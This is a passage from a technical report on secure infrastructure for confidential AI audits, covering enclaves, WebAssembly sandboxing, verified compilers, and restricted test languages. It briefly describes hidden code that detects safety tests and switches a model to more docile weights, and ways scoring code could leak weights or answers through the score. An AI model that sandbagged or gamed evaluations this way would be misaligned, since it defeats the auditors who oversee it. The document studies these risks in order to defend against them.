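The KTH system also lets the machine's operator restore an older version of a program. Birgersson and colleagues consider this a limited risk, because the older version met the same specification. In an audit, the hash *h*_T would reveal the substitution.

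*Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026) presents a simpler check for programs that direct AI models and tools. The developer compiles the program to WebAssembly. A certifier confirms that every outside function it imports is on an approved list, then signs a hash of the program and a hash of the findings. None of the approved functions can act on the outside world, so the program can only return a description of an action, such as a web request, which a trusted interpreter can carry out or refuse. Before loading the program, the system checks the certificate and reads the imports again, which takes about 50 microseconds for programs of 121 to 133 KB.

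This approach is closer to confinement than to proof. McCann describes the certificate as more of an attestation than a logical proof, and the design's pen-and-paper security proofs have not been machine-checked. Since the system rereads the imports anyway, the certificate mainly records who approved the program and against which list. The design also does not guarantee confidentiality, because a certified program can put secret data into the request it describes, so an audit harness using this design would still need an output gate.

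The three methods work best together. The core can confine all test content and also require a proof for scoring rules simple enough to specify in full. The parties can then approve only the release policy, which is short and rarely changes.

### Splitting one enclave or chaining several

A harness can give each stage of an audit its own enclave and link the stages through attestations, instead of dividing one enclave. *Cove* (2026) takes this approach. Earlier audit schemes each built a custom protocol, so every new combination of parties and secrets needed a new chain of trust. Cove provides reusable steps that an audit's designers can assemble into a workflow. Its open-source version has run an attested benchmark with confidential data on Intel's TDX.

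In the running example, one enclave could run the model server while another held the prompts and scoring code. The test enclave would check the model enclave's attestation before sending it a prompt. If R₁ now stands for the model enclave's signed record and H for the hash function, the test enclave could sign

R₂ = (*m*₂, H(R₁), *h*_T, *h*_P, *r*, *n*)

where *m*₂ is its own measurement. A reader could follow the chain from the score back to the weights.

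Hardware would then separate the two sides' code more strongly than a software sandbox, so a bug in the model server could not expose the scoring code. But the model server would still receive every prompt in plaintext, inside an enclave with a network connection. That enclave would need its own fixed core to stop the server from sending the prompts elsewhere.

Chaining enclaves also creates links that someone can misdirect or observe. WhatsApp's system consists of several enclaves. Hess and colleagues found that one of them might accept a genuine enclave of the wrong type as its partner, and that a network observer could estimate the length of the model's encrypted answers. In a single enclave, these messages would never leave protected memory.

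Chaining enclaves makes most sense for stages that happen at different times, such as preparing a model, auditing it and later serving it to customers. Within the audit itself, the core would have to confine the model server whether there were one enclave or two, so a second enclave adds protection but doesn't make the trusted software much smaller.

### Where the boundary fails

An operator who cannot alter the measured core may still be able to influence it through unmeasured settings or descriptions of the hardware.

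The audit of WhatsApp's system shows how easily this can happen. Six Trail of Bits consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025, with full access to the source code, and returned in April and May to review Meta's fixes. The table groups their 28 findings by type.

| Type of flaw | Findings | High severity | Fixed / partly / open | Main fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured or unsafe input from the host | 4 | 2 | 4 / 0 / 0 | Restrict settings; measure device tables; close unused ports |
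| Incomplete checks of the hardware | 5 | 4 | 3 / 2 / 0 | Add a nonce; verify patch levels and GPUs; log chip identities |
| Published hashes that do not reliably identify the software | 6 | 2 | 3 / 1 / 2 | Automate builds; reject test logs and expired entries |
| Leaks through logs, message length or processor behaviour | 4 | 0 | 1 / 0 / 3 | Turn on processor protections |
| Ways to single out particular users | 5 | 0 | 3 / 0 / 2 | Fetch keys through a third party |
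| Weak or outdated encryption and file formats | 4 | 0 | 2 / 1 / 1 | Update libraries; stop loading files that can run code |

Two of the high-severity flaws involved unmeasured input. One concerned environment variables, the named settings a program reads when it starts. The enclave loaded them from a file after the measurement, and some variables can make a program load additional code. Meta now allows only a fixed set of variables and limits each value to 50 characters, which must be letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes.

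The other concerned ACPI tables, which describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. The hypervisor supplies these tables, and they can contain instructions that the operating system runs. Meta replaced the bootloader with one that checks the tables against an expected hash, and the measurement now covers that hash.

A small core could avoid the first problem by accepting no settings. It can do without ACPI tables only if its kernel doesn't need them, which is a reason to prefer a kernel written for a few known devices.

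Even when an enclave's measurement is correct, missing or flawed checks can leave the system insecure. WhatsApp's app did not require a fresh attestation for each connection, so someone who had broken into an enclave once could have kept using its old report. The app also accepted the firmware's information about its security patches, which compromised firmware could have falsified. It now compares that information with a certificate signed by AMD. The enclave did not check whether the GPU was genuine. In an audit harness, the developer's and evaluator's software would check the attestation's freshness and the firmware's patches, and the core would check the GPU, so the parties need to review their own checking software as well as the core.

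One of the less serious findings was that the app accepted log entries of any age, so an enclave image with a known flaw would have stayed acceptable indefinitely. Entries for enclave images now expire after three weeks. A core that rarely changes needs a similar rule, because a version with a newly discovered flaw would still have a recognized measurement.

Another finding concerned weights stored as pickle files, a Python format that can run code when a program opens it. Hashing these files does not make them safe to load. Meta switched to a model server that does not accept them.

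All eight high-severity flaws concerned how the parties load, check or identify the software, and the core of a divided harness would do most of that work. This supports concentrating review on the core, but it does not show that model servers are safe, because the consultants did not analyse in depth the open-source software that runs the model. They also did not review AMD's and Nvidia's firmware.

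### From reviewed source to measured binary

Outsiders could not rebuild Meta's enclave images, a high-severity flaw that Meta only partly fixed. Hess and colleagues found that engineers compiled the bootloader by hand and that the system fetched it from internal storage. A single employee could have altered the bootloader without leaving a trace in the source code. Meta has since automated its builds and records where each component comes from, but the complete image is still not reproducible.

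Reproducible builds require everything that affects the output to be the same each time. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins et al., 2025) lists common obstacles, including timestamps, file listing order, and uninitialised memory. Every library a program includes must also be reproducible. The Debian project, which maintains a large Linux distribution, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. About 2% of the packages in its 2023 release still could not be reproduced, down from 6.1% in 2017.

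An attestable build uses an enclave to show which source code produced a binary. An open-source machine image starts in the enclave, downloads the source, and records its hash before compiling it. The enclave then issues an attestation that binds the source hash to the binary and the machine image, and a public log records the attestation. The compilation has to run in a sandbox because a malicious build script could otherwise tamper with the software that records the hashes, and the attestation would not reveal it.

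The prototype added 42 seconds of start-up time and made builds take about 14% longer, or up to 68% longer with stronger sandboxes. It compiled the Linux kernel and Clang, a large compiler, and Clang needed no changes to its source or build scripts. Hugenroth and colleagues formally verified their design with Tamarin, a protocol-checking tool.

The core is a good candidate for a reproducible build because it is small and has few dependencies. A secret model server is better suited to an attestable build. A reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement could read the server's source, and the attestation would show the evaluator that the binary came from that source without revealing the code. Attestable builds could also help with Google's Confidential Space image, which outsiders cannot rebuild.

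A reproducible build lets one honest person expose a false binary by repeating the build, whereas an attestable build requires everyone to trust the chip maker and the image that runs the compiler. Hugenroth and colleagues propose combining the two methods by running a reproducible build in enclaves from several chip makers. If all the enclaves produce the same binary, a user can rely on it as long as at least one of the makers is trustworthy.

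## Confining test code with WebAssembly and checked machine code

The core has to run the evaluator's test code safely even though the developer has not read it. It could give that code its own process, but both parties would then have to trust the operating system's kernel to keep the processes apart. Software fault isolation, a technique from 1993, instead uses a compiler to add checks to the program's machine instructions. These checks stop the program from accessing memory outside its own area, so it can share a process with the core. WebAssembly (Wasm), the program format in 2cVM, builds on this technique.

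### How WebAssembly confines a program

The runtime, the software that loads and runs a Wasm program, gives the program one continuous block of memory. *WAVEN* (Wang, Ji et al., 2025) explains that the program's addresses are 32-bit offsets from the start of this block. To find the real location, the runtime adds the program's address *a* to the block's starting address *B* and ensures that *B* + *a* lies inside the block. The program cannot address the core's keys or the weights because they lie outside the block.

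Wasm also restricts where a program can jump. It has conditions, loops and blocks, but no instruction for jumping to an arbitrary location. A program can choose which function to call while it runs, but only by giving a position in a table of functions. The runtime checks that the position exists and that the function there has the expected number and types of inputs and outputs. The program cannot access return addresses, so an attacker cannot redirect it by overwriting one.

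Anything else requires a host call, and a Wasm program has to list the host calls it needs before it starts. Many runtimes offer a standard set, the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI), for files, networks and clocks. An audit core can offer far fewer calls. The test code in the running example needs only two, one that sends a prompt to the model and returns the answer, and one that submits the result. The core would refuse to load a program that listed a call for opening a network connection.

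These rules protect everything outside the sandbox, but not the program's own data. A bug in the scoring code can still overwrite the answer key and produce a false score. 32-bit addresses also limit the sandbox to 4 GB of memory. That is ample for 2,000 prompts but too small for 140 GB of weights, so the model server needs another form of confinement.

### One scoring function from source to machine code

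Suppose the evaluator asks multiple-choice questions and compares the first letter of each answer with the correct letter. In C, the function could be:

```
int pass(char *answer, char *key) { return *answer == *key; }
```

An ordinary compiler such as Clang turns this into Wasm:

```
local.get 0    ;; address of the answer
i32.load8_u    ;; read one byte there
local.get 1    ;; address of the correct letter
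i32.load8_u    ;; read one byte there
i32.eq         ;; 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0
```

A second compiler, usually part of the runtime, translates the Wasm into instructions for the processor. On an Intel or AMD chip, the first read could become:

```
mov   eax, eax               ; clear the upper 32 bits of the address
movzx ecx, byte [rdi + rax]  ; read the byte at B + address
```

The register `rdi` holds *B*. The first line ensures that `rax` is below 2³², so the second line cannot read more than 4 GB above *B*. Without the first line, `rax` could hold any 64-bit number, and the second line could read any byte in the process, including the weights.

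Lucet, a compiler that the cloud company Fastly has used, avoids a separate comparison for each read by reserving 8 GB of address space for every program, starting at address *B*. The program can use the first 4 GB. The rest is a guard region, and the processor stops any program that touches it. A read may add two offsets to *B*, each below 2³², so its address is always below *B* + 2³³, the end of the reserved space.

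| Step | Who or what performs it | What an error could allow |
|---|---|---|
| C to Wasm | The evaluator's compiler | A false score, but no escape |
| Wasm to machine code | The runtime's compiler | Test code reads keys or weights |
| Setting up memory and loading the code | The runtime | Sandboxes overlap, or the guard region is missing |
| Host calls | The runtime or the core | The core reads or writes the wrong memory for the test code |
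| Execution | The processor and the guest kernel | Any of the above |

The developer can ignore the first compiler because the later steps must confine any Wasm it produces. The second compiler is the larger risk. It speeds up programs by moving or deleting checks that seem unnecessary, and it sometimes makes mistakes. One such mistake in Lucet let a malicious program read arbitrary memory. *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* (Bosamiya, Lim and Parno, 2022) lists similar flaws in the Wasm compilers of Chrome and Safari.

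### Checking what the compiler produced

Checking one compiled program is easier than proving that a compiler always works. *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* (Russian for "trust, but verify"; Johnson, Thien and colleagues, 2021) describes VeriWasm, which checks the machine code that the Lucet compiler produces. The compiler can then be complicated, because a mistake in it should lead only to a rejected program.

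VeriWasm first converts the binary back into a list of instructions and rejects direct calls to the operating system, along with any other instruction outside an approved set. It then goes through each function and records what it can establish about every register. For the scoring function, it starts with the fact that `rdi` holds *B*. After `mov eax, eax`, it adds that `rax` is below 2³², so it accepts the read on the next line. If the compiler had left out the `mov`, VeriWasm would have no bound on `rax` and would reject the program. Similar rules cover the stack, global variables and jumps.

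The team proved that these rules are sufficient, using the proof assistant Coq. They defined a simplified processor language in which a program that breaks out of its sandbox gets stuck, meaning that it has no valid next step. The theorem is

verify(*p*) = safe ⇒ *p* never gets stuck

for every program *p* in that language. Writing the proof exposed several missing checks in early versions of the tool. However, the proof covers a Coq model of the analysis, and the step that turns the binary into instructions remains unproved.

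VeriWasm caught all 11 sandbox bugs in a test suite and accepted all 119 real programs it was tested on. The median check took 1.7 seconds, though one program took three minutes. These times would be easily acceptable in an audit, since the core would check each new version of the test code only once. The tool's age is a bigger obstacle. The package page for *VeriWasm* (2021) dates its latest release to October 2021, and Fastly has since used a different runtime, Wasmtime, in production.

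### Compilers that produce only confined code

Bosamiya and colleagues built two compilers that guarantee confinement themselves. The first, vWasm, inserts memory checks in a formally verified stage. The team proved that any program this stage produces, if started in an acceptable state, never accesses memory outside its sandbox. Bugs in earlier stages therefore can't break confinement. The team still has to trust the proof tools, a model of the processor, the assembler, and the later stage that writes out the assembly code.

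The proof does not cover whether the program computes the right answer. Random testing found more than 15 errors in vWasm that gave wrong results, although none broke the sandbox. Standard Wasm stops a program that reads outside its memory, whereas vWasm usually redirects the read to an address inside that memory. This keeps the weights safe, but a faulty scoring program could keep running and report a false score. Bosamiya and colleagues note that vWasm could stop the program instead.

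Their other compiler, rWasm, translates Wasm into Rust and forbids the language's `unsafe` features, so the Rust compiler has to reject or guard any access outside the program's memory. rWasm took one person-month to build, compared with about two person-years for vWasm, and the programs it produces run much faster. But the guarantee depends on the entire Rust compiler, which is far too large for two parties to review. If the core had to compile the test code, rWasm would make the core bigger.

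### Checking instructions one at a time

VeriWasm has to follow values through whole functions because Lucet may separate a check from the read it protects. Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), a sandbox for ordinary ARM64 machine code, avoids this because its checker accepts any sequence of instructions from a permitted list.

Register `x21` holds the sandbox's start address, and no permitted instruction can change it. Programs read and write memory mainly through another register, `x18`. The only permitted way to set `x18` is to add the lower 32 bits of another register to `x21`, which always gives an address within the sandbox's 4 GB. A modified compiler rewrites ordinary programs to follow these rules. If its output breaks a rule, the checker rejects the program.

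Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, proved that the list is safe. Let *I* be a condition on the registers, *s* the processor's state before an instruction and *s*′ its state afterwards. For every permitted instruction, an automatic solver showed that if *I*(*s*) holds, then

1. no access outside the sandbox succeeds, and
2. either the program stops or *I*(*s*′) holds.

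If *I* holds at the start, it therefore holds after every step, however long the program runs. The condition is about 20 lines long. The solver took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of LFI's two memory layouts. It found no errors in the permitted list, but the work exposed gaps in LFI's written specification.

This design is attractive for a small core because the checker does little more than look up instructions in a list. But the proof applies only to ARM64, while the Gemini pilot and most confidential virtual machines described so far use Intel or AMD chips. Sotoudeh and Yedidia expect the x86 version to need a much larger list, partly because some x86 operations take several instructions. They also assume that LFI's runtime is correct.

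### Proving the host calls

A host call runs outside the sandbox, so the compiler's checks no longer apply. Suppose the test code calls the core to write the model's answer to a 1,000-byte buffer at address 4,294,967,000. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum of the address and the length wraps around to 704. If the core compared only this sum with the size of the sandbox, it would accept the request and could then write the answer over its own data, such as the release policy.

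In *WaVe*, Johnson, Laufer and colleagues found integer overflows of this kind in two Wasm runtimes, WAMR and Wasmer. They also describe a Wasmer host call for deleting a folder that checked the folder's path and produced a safe version of it, but then deleted the folder at the original, unchecked path. Eight other Wasmer host calls handled paths correctly.

WaVe is a runtime in which an automatic verifier, Prusti, checks the code behind all 45 WASI host calls. A specification describes what each operating-system call may do, such as writing *n* bytes at an address or opening a file. A separate policy limits sandboxed programs to their own memory, their own folder, and network addresses on a fixed list. If any host call could break the policy for some input, Prusti rejects the runtime before it can run.

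The policy is 43 lines long, and the operating-system specifications are 567. Reviewers also have to trust definitions and extensions to Prusti, for a total of 1,357 lines. That is a manageable amount to read, but it makes the paper's phrase "completely removing the runtime from the trusted computing base" a little too strong. Rerunning the full verification takes 30 to 60 minutes, according to the *WaVe* code repository.

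WaVe's proof does not cover sandboxes with several threads, interference from other processes, or the code that loads programs. An audit core could avoid some of these problems by loading one single-threaded program and giving it no files. It would also need only two host calls, which are easier to verify than WaVe's 45. WaVe's short, central policy is probably the more useful precedent, because both sides could read such a policy before agreeing to an audit.

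### Proving a whole engine

*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) goes further and proves a property of an entire executable file. SafeJIT runs a subset of JavaScript, not Wasm. Its just-in-time compiler produces new machine code while a script runs, so nobody can inspect that code in advance.

According to the theorem, the program never executes an invalid instruction, touches forbidden memory or makes an improper system call in a model of a Linux process, whatever the script, command line or file system. Because the proof concerns the finished machine code, nobody has to trust the C compiler that produced it. Reviewers still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux, and the proof assistant Lean. For the Intel and AMD version, they also have to trust a script that extracts the program from the file.

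The model allows only twelve system calls, and none of them opens a network connection, so the theorem implies that no script can make SafeJIT open one. The theorem alone does not rule out reading or overwriting the wrong object in memory that the process is allowed to use. Ebner's proof establishes much more about memory, but the theorem's statement leaves this out. It would still be safer for the core to run SafeJIT in a separate process, away from the weights.

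AI coding agents, guided by Ebner alone, wrote the engine and the proof in four weeks. The proof is about 75 times as long as the C code, but Lean checks the proof automatically, so human reviewers can concentrate on the theorem and the models. A similar proof for a small Wasm runtime now looks practical, although Ebner had not yet released SafeJIT's code or proofs when the paper appeared.

### Choosing a checker for the core

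| System | What the proof or argument establishes | Code and proof | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriWasm | Accepted Lucet output stays in its sandbox | 3,000 lines of Rust; 1,800 of Coq | None while the program runs |
| vWasm | All compiled programs stay in their sandbox | About 14,800 lines, including proofs | 3.8 times native running time in an image-conversion test |
| rWasm | The same, by an informal argument from Rust's safety | About 3,700 lines; no formal proof | 1.3 times native running time in the same test |
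| LFI's checker | Permitted instructions never reach outside the sandbox | About 20 lines for the condition, plus the solver's tools | Not measured in the 2025 paper |
| WaVe | Host calls respect limits on memory, files and networks | 7,264 lines, including proofs | Less host-call delay than Wasmtime in all seven applications tested |
| SafeJIT | The engine never crashes in the model | 6,500 lines of C; 485,000 of Lean | Compiled scripts run 2.6 to 9.3 times as fast as interpreted ones on an AMD chip |

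The speed figures are not directly comparable because each team used different programs and baselines. The code sizes are not directly comparable either. A reviewer of vWasm mainly needs to read the processor model and the stage that writes out assembly, about 3,500 lines in total, while the proof tools check most of the rest.

The systems do not yet form a complete verified sandbox. WaVe and VeriWasm would complement each other, but the WaVe team compiled its programs with wasm2c, and VeriWasm accepts only Lucet's output. Combining them would require extending one of the two.

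For simple scoring code, the core may not need a compiler. An interpreter reads Wasm instructions and carries them out itself, so it never runs machine code derived from the evaluator's program. In Bosamiya and colleagues' tests, vWasm was on average two to three times as fast as the interpreters and 3.5 to 7.5 times slower than the other compilers, so interpreted Wasm takes roughly 7 to 22 times as long to run as code from those compilers. If scoring an answer takes a millisecond when compiled, scoring all 2,000 would take 2 seconds compiled and at most about 45 seconds interpreted, a small difference compared with the time the model needs to answer.

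An interpreter can still have bugs, but it is usually much simpler than an optimising compiler, and at least one verified Wasm interpreter exists. An interpreter would be too slow, however, if the scoring code were a neural network, like the classifier that judged ToxicChat answers in the Cambridge prototype.

### WebAssembly inside enclaves

Several teams have put Wasm runtimes in enclaves. *A Comprehensive Trusted Runtime for WebAssembly with Intel SGX* (2023) describes Twine, the best documented of these systems. Twine runs WAMR, a small general-purpose runtime written in C, inside an SGX enclave. It encrypts the files a program saves and produces an attestation that covers the runtime. Credora, a financial company, used Twine in production to calculate credit scores, at 0.7 to 1.17 times the speed of its original software. The team has merged Twine into WAMR, where the work continues.

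Twine's security assumptions are too optimistic for an audit. It assumes that the Wasm runtime has no vulnerabilities, although the WaVe team found an overflow in WAMR. It also assumes that the programs inside are curious but follow the rules, whereas the developer has to plan for test code that tries to steal the weights.

Twine also runs programs already compiled to machine code. If the evaluator supplied such a file, the sandbox would depend on the evaluator's compiler. To avoid this, the core would have to accept only Wasm and compile or interpret it itself, or check the machine code as VeriWasm does.

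The Twine paper compares several alternatives:

| Project | Hardware | Design and state |
|---|---|---|
| AccTEE | Intel SGX | Research prototype for measuring how much computing a program uses; runs Google's V8 engine on a library version of Linux |
| WaTZ | Arm TrustZone | Runs precompiled Wasm and supports attestation; no WASI layer for files or networks |
| Enarx | Several, including Intel and AMD | Open source; supports networks and attestation; as of 2023, no file system and only just-in-time compilation |

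AccTEE would be a poor basis for a small trusted computing base because it includes a browser engine and much of Linux. Test code wouldn't need the features WaTZ lacks, since it should have no access to files or a network, but auditing a large model would require different hardware from what WaTZ uses.

Moving a verified sandbox into an enclave can also invalidate its proof. VeriWasm, WaVe and LFI all rely on guard regions, which stop a program that tries to access memory beyond its sandbox. Wang and colleagues point out that SGX enclaves do not support guard regions, so the runtime has to compare addresses in software. The masks and comparisons in vWasm and rWasm do not need guard regions. Guard regions do work in a confidential virtual machine, but the guest kernel sets them up, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base.

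Software comparisons need not slow programs much. Turning off vWasm's confinement stage changed running times by only about 0.2%. Wang and colleagues added a more elaborate scheme to WAMR that lets programs share selected pages of memory, some of them read-only. Compared with WAMR alone, this slowed a set of standard calculations by about 10%, a database by 13% and a machine-learning task by 6%. An audit core can do without such sharing, because copying 2,000 prompts between sandboxes takes almost no time.

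### Checking native code inside the enclave

A core can also accept ordinary machine code instead of Wasm and check it directly. The evaluator compiles the test code outside the enclave with a special compiler that adds safety checks. Before the core runs the program, a small checker inside it confirms that these checks are present.

Deflection's compiler adds security annotations to a program, and a checker in the enclave verifies that the annotations enforce the agreed rules. An earlier system, Ryoan, disassembles the program and checks its instructions against the rules of Native Client, Google's predecessor to Wasm. The Twine paper reports an overhead of up to 32% for Deflection and an overhead of 100% for Ryoan on genetic data, and says that neither can run existing programs without changes.

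Microsoft's /CONFIDENTIAL, which Sinha, Costa and colleagues presented in 2016, divides the proof into two parts. People verify a small library once, to show that it encrypts everything it sends out. An automatic tool then checks each application's machine code, to show that the application communicates only through the library and cannot tamper with it. The compiler stays outside the trusted computing base. But the tool relies on a theorem prover and would be heavy to put in the core. The Dafny-based system described earlier had the same problem, and its checks ran far slower inside the enclave than outside.

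For new test code, Wasm is probably the better choice, because many languages already compile to it and its rules are public. Checked machine code makes more sense when the evaluator's program runs too slowly as Wasm.

### What confinement leaves open

A host call can be free of memory errors and still cause harm that its designers did not foresee. Bosamiya and colleagues exclude this problem from their proofs because they cannot know which calls a core will offer. In an audit, the call that submits a result is the obvious concern. Even if it accepts only a number from 0 to 2,000, that number can carry almost 11 bits of secret data.

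Errors in a specification are harder to notice because the proof still succeeds. After VeriWasm was published, researchers learned that it had missed a serious flaw in Lucet and Wasmtime because its specification treated signed and unsigned numbers incorrectly. SafeJIT's first processor model assumed that newly written code always takes effect immediately, which is not true on RISC-V chips. When Ebner corrected the model, the proof failed, revealing that the engine ignored an error it should have handled. An agent based on a different AI model had pointed out the weak assumption within minutes. Core designers could use the same kind of review and also test their specifications against real systems, as the WaVe team did.

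None of these guarantees cover timing. Test code can signal a secret by varying how long it runs, and small delays can sometimes reveal one program's data to another on the same processor. Withholding the clock from test code makes such delays harder to measure from inside the sandbox, but an observer outside the enclave can still see how long the audit takes.

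## Restricting test code with small languages and lists of permitted operations

A sandbox limits what test code can reach but lets it compute anything. A harness can also limit what the code can express, so that a harmful program is hard to write or easy to spot. For example, the double-blind evaluation method used in the Gemini pilots lets each party hide code from the other if that code calls only approved operations.

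### Hidden code and the approved list

Trask and colleagues observe that a secret program consists of functions, which consist of smaller functions. The smallest functions, such as adding two tensors (arrays of numbers), are so elementary that they contain no trade secrets.

1. The elementary operations come from open-source libraries such as PyTorch and JAX, so both parties can inspect them.
2. The parties approve only operations that neither send data out of the enclave nor write it somewhere from which it could leave. PyTorch's addition function qualifies, but TensorFlow's network server does not.
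3. Code that calls only approved operations therefore cannot send data out.
4. A party can show most of its program, black out the rest, and have a tool check the blacked-out parts against the list.

The tool is syft-restrict. Each party uploads its code to the enclave and receives the other's redacted version, with an attestation that the redactions call only approved operations. The enclave runs the code once both parties have approved it. In the running example, the developer might see this much of the evaluator's scoring function:

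```
def score(answer, key):
    [hidden; calls only: lower, strip, equals]
```

The list can stay the same for many audits, so the parties can review it once and reuse it.

### Where the argument is weak

Step 3 works for sending data, because if no single operation can open a channel, no combination of them can. Most other harms, however, can come from combining operations that are harmless individually. Suppose the developer's hidden code multiplies a numerical representation of the prompt by a matrix, adds a constant and compares the result with a threshold. Together, these operations form a simple classifier, which the code could use to detect safety tests and switch to a more docile set of weights. The parties could not ban these operations, because the language model needs them to run.

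Trask and colleagues want the list of operations approved for the evaluator's hidden code to contain only those that are "non-ip-leaking", but whether code leaks depends on how it combines operations. If the scoring code can read the weights, it can use just multiplication and addition to pack several of them into one large number and return it as the score. The approved list therefore does not replace an output gate.

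Even the basic check is difficult in Python. The function that `x.add(y)` calls depends on what `x` is when the line runs, and a program can replace its own methods while running. A program can also find the class of almost any value, and from there reach many other classes loaded in the same process, including some that open files. A tool that only reads the source code has to forbid such features or risk missing what a call does. Trask and colleagues do not explain how syft-restrict handles this.

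One alternative is to check calls while the program runs. *safepyrun 0.2.11* (Howard, 2026) is a Python sandbox for code written by language models. According to its documentation page, *safepython*, a function intercepts every attribute access and checks anything callable against the approved list. A second layer blocks network access, new processes and writes outside approved folders, except inside functions that the user has marked as trusted. Howard says it runs code "safely(ish)", which is good enough for a convenience tool but not for protecting a company's weights.

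PySyft once relied on RestrictedPython, a library that limits what Python code can do, and PyUp's *PyPi* (2023) records an update to that library for a security fix. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026) describes a more serious problem, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. PySyft versions up to 0.9.5 ran approved functions inside the server's own process, without isolation or any check for dangerous operations, so a malicious function that got past the human reviewer could take over the server. The Gemini pilot used version 0.10, which is outside the affected range, but the advisory listed no fix.

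PySyft also lets a data owner attach policies to a function. One example in OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* ties a function to a particular dataset and lets it run only once. Such policies limit which data the function receives and how often it runs, but the owner still has to read the code to know what it does with the data.

Every approved operation also becomes part of the trusted computing base. Approving matrix multiplication means trusting the code that performs it, and a memory error in that code could let hidden code run operations that are not on the list. On Nvidia chips, PyTorch usually multiplies matrices with Nvidia's proprietary libraries, so the parties cannot read all of the code they are trusting. Even less of the code was open in the Gemini pilot, because Google kept some of its own operations closed.

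An earlier design needs a much shorter list because it restricts only how data can leave the enclave. In *Confidential Attestation* (2020), a checker inside the enclave inspects the hidden program's machine code. The data's owner can allow the program only one kind of outside call, to return results, and can limit how many bits it returns. A drug company might receive one bit saying whether a hospital has suitable patients for a trial, or one byte giving their number. The checker also rejects programs that could write to memory outside the enclave or modify their own code. The program can otherwise perform any computation, so new libraries do not lengthen the list.

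### A language made for tests

The parties could avoid Python's difficulties by writing tests in a language that has only the operations they need. The running example would take five lines:

```
count = 0
for each (prompt, key) in tests:
    answer = ask(prompt)
    count = count + first_letter_is(answer, key)
submit(count)
```

This language has one kind of loop, which goes through a fixed list once. Programs written in it can send the model a question, apply a scoring rule from a short menu, add numbers, and submit a whole number. They cannot refer to the weights, a file or a memory address. A reviewer who knows these rules can tell that the program will stop after 2,000 questions and submit a number from 0 to 2,000.

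The interpreter would probably need only a few hundred lines, mostly to read the test file and compare text. The evaluator could publish the program, because all the secrets are in `tests`. The developer would then know how the scoring works without seeing any prompts. This fails only when the scoring rule is also secret.

Simple operations can still combine to reveal more than intended. Suppose the evaluator chooses ten questions and includes the first once, the second twice, the third four times, and so on up to 512 copies of the tenth, for a total of 1,023 prompts. If the model always answers the same prompt the same way, the number of passes reveals the result of every question. A count of 709, for example, is 512 + 128 + 64 + 4 + 1, so the model passed questions 1, 3, 7, 8 and 10. The interpreter could reject duplicates, but the evaluator could reword them. The language still limits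 this leak to the model's answers, since the program cannot read the weights.

The bigger drawback is the number of tests the language cannot express.

| Test | What the language would need |
|---|---|
| Conversation with follow-up questions | A record of earlier answers |
| Attack that adapts to the model's replies | A program or second model that writes new prompts |
| Agent that uses tools | Files, programs and perhaps a simulated network |
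| Programming task | A safe way to run code the model has written |
| Toxicity rating | A neural network that classifies answers |
| Study of the model's internals | Access to activations or token probabilities |

Follow-up questions would be easy to add, but tool use, which evaluators of capable models often want to test, would require something close to a complete computer. Trask and colleagues note that evaluators also already need internal access to probe activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer) and to measure the probability the model assigns to each token. But a program that can read those numbers has much more information it could leak.

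If the interpreter is part of the core, every new operation also means another review of the core.

### A general interpreter inside WebAssembly

An evaluator who needs a more powerful language can supply an interpreter with the tests. The standard Python interpreter already compiles to WebAssembly, so the core could run it in a sandbox like any other test content. The evaluator's Python code could still use the tricks that defeat an approved list, but it could reach only what is inside the sandbox. The approved list would shrink to the two host calls that send prompts and submit the result.

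The developer does not have to trust the Python interpreter's hundreds of thousands of lines of code to protect the weights, but the evaluator does have to trust them to produce a correct score. The program also runs more slowly because the interpreter runs on top of another system, and Python libraries that contain machine code need a WebAssembly version. These drawbacks would usually be acceptable for scoring 2,000 short answers. An agent that needs a full Linux system would require stronger isolation and more memory than this arrangement offers.

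### A language model as the interpreter

Some scoring rules are hard to write in any programming language, such as a rule for judging whether an answer would give real help to someone building a weapon. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model as the trusted third party for such tasks.

In Shumailov and colleagues' version of the millionaires' problem, the two people agree on a model, a prompt asking which number is larger, and limits on the input and output. The inputs must be 32-bit integers, and the only permitted outputs are "first" and "second". The system must also prevent the model from remembering anything between runs. Shumailov and colleagues see the approach as mainly useful for unstructured tasks, where designing a formal language would be infeasible.

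*auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* (2026) describes a system in which both parties sign a Plan before an enclave runs it. The Plan specifies the inputs, the steps (Python code or calls to a language model) and the outputs. A related workshop paper, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, applies the idea to AI companies that monitor customers' conversations for misuse. An open-source model classifies the conversations, and the enclave never evaluates queries outside the agreed scope. Both sides must sign again to change the scope.

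In an example Plan, a model first compares the company's query with a published monitoring policy and answers VALID or INVALID. An audit harness could use the same step to check secret prompts against a published description of the test. The developer would gain some assurance that the prompts fit the description, without reading them. But if the model wrongly answered VALID, the harness would accept a test the developer had not agreed to.

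### What the Agentic Witnessing experiments found

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) tests a model's judgement on a related task, inspecting private source code. The code stays on its owner's machine. An auditing agent, designed to run in an enclave, can make three kinds of call to that machine, to read a file, list the files or search them. An outside party sends the agent true-or-false questions, and a simple filter blocks every reply except "true", "false", "unsure" and "error". With a limit of 40 questions, the answers can reveal at most 40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits.

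The system also records everything the agent reads by adding each request and reply to a hash chain, much as a measurement register accumulates hashes during start-up. The chain starts from hashes of all the files, so the owner cannot change a file after seeing what the agent is asking about. Both sides sign the chain.

The prototype only emulated an enclave. It sent the material to Gemini 3 Pro Preview on an outside server, so the owner had to trust the model's provider with the code. Rowstron audited 21 public code repositories that accompany research papers, then repeated the audits with a randomly chosen wrong paper. The first audits took about 20 to 85 minutes each.

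| Question about the code | Right paper | Wrong paper | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it implement the paper? | 18 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | 21 no | 20 |
| Is there good evidence that it produced the results? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no | 19 |
| Is it complete and tested? | 17 yes, 4 no | 15 yes, 6 no | 6 |
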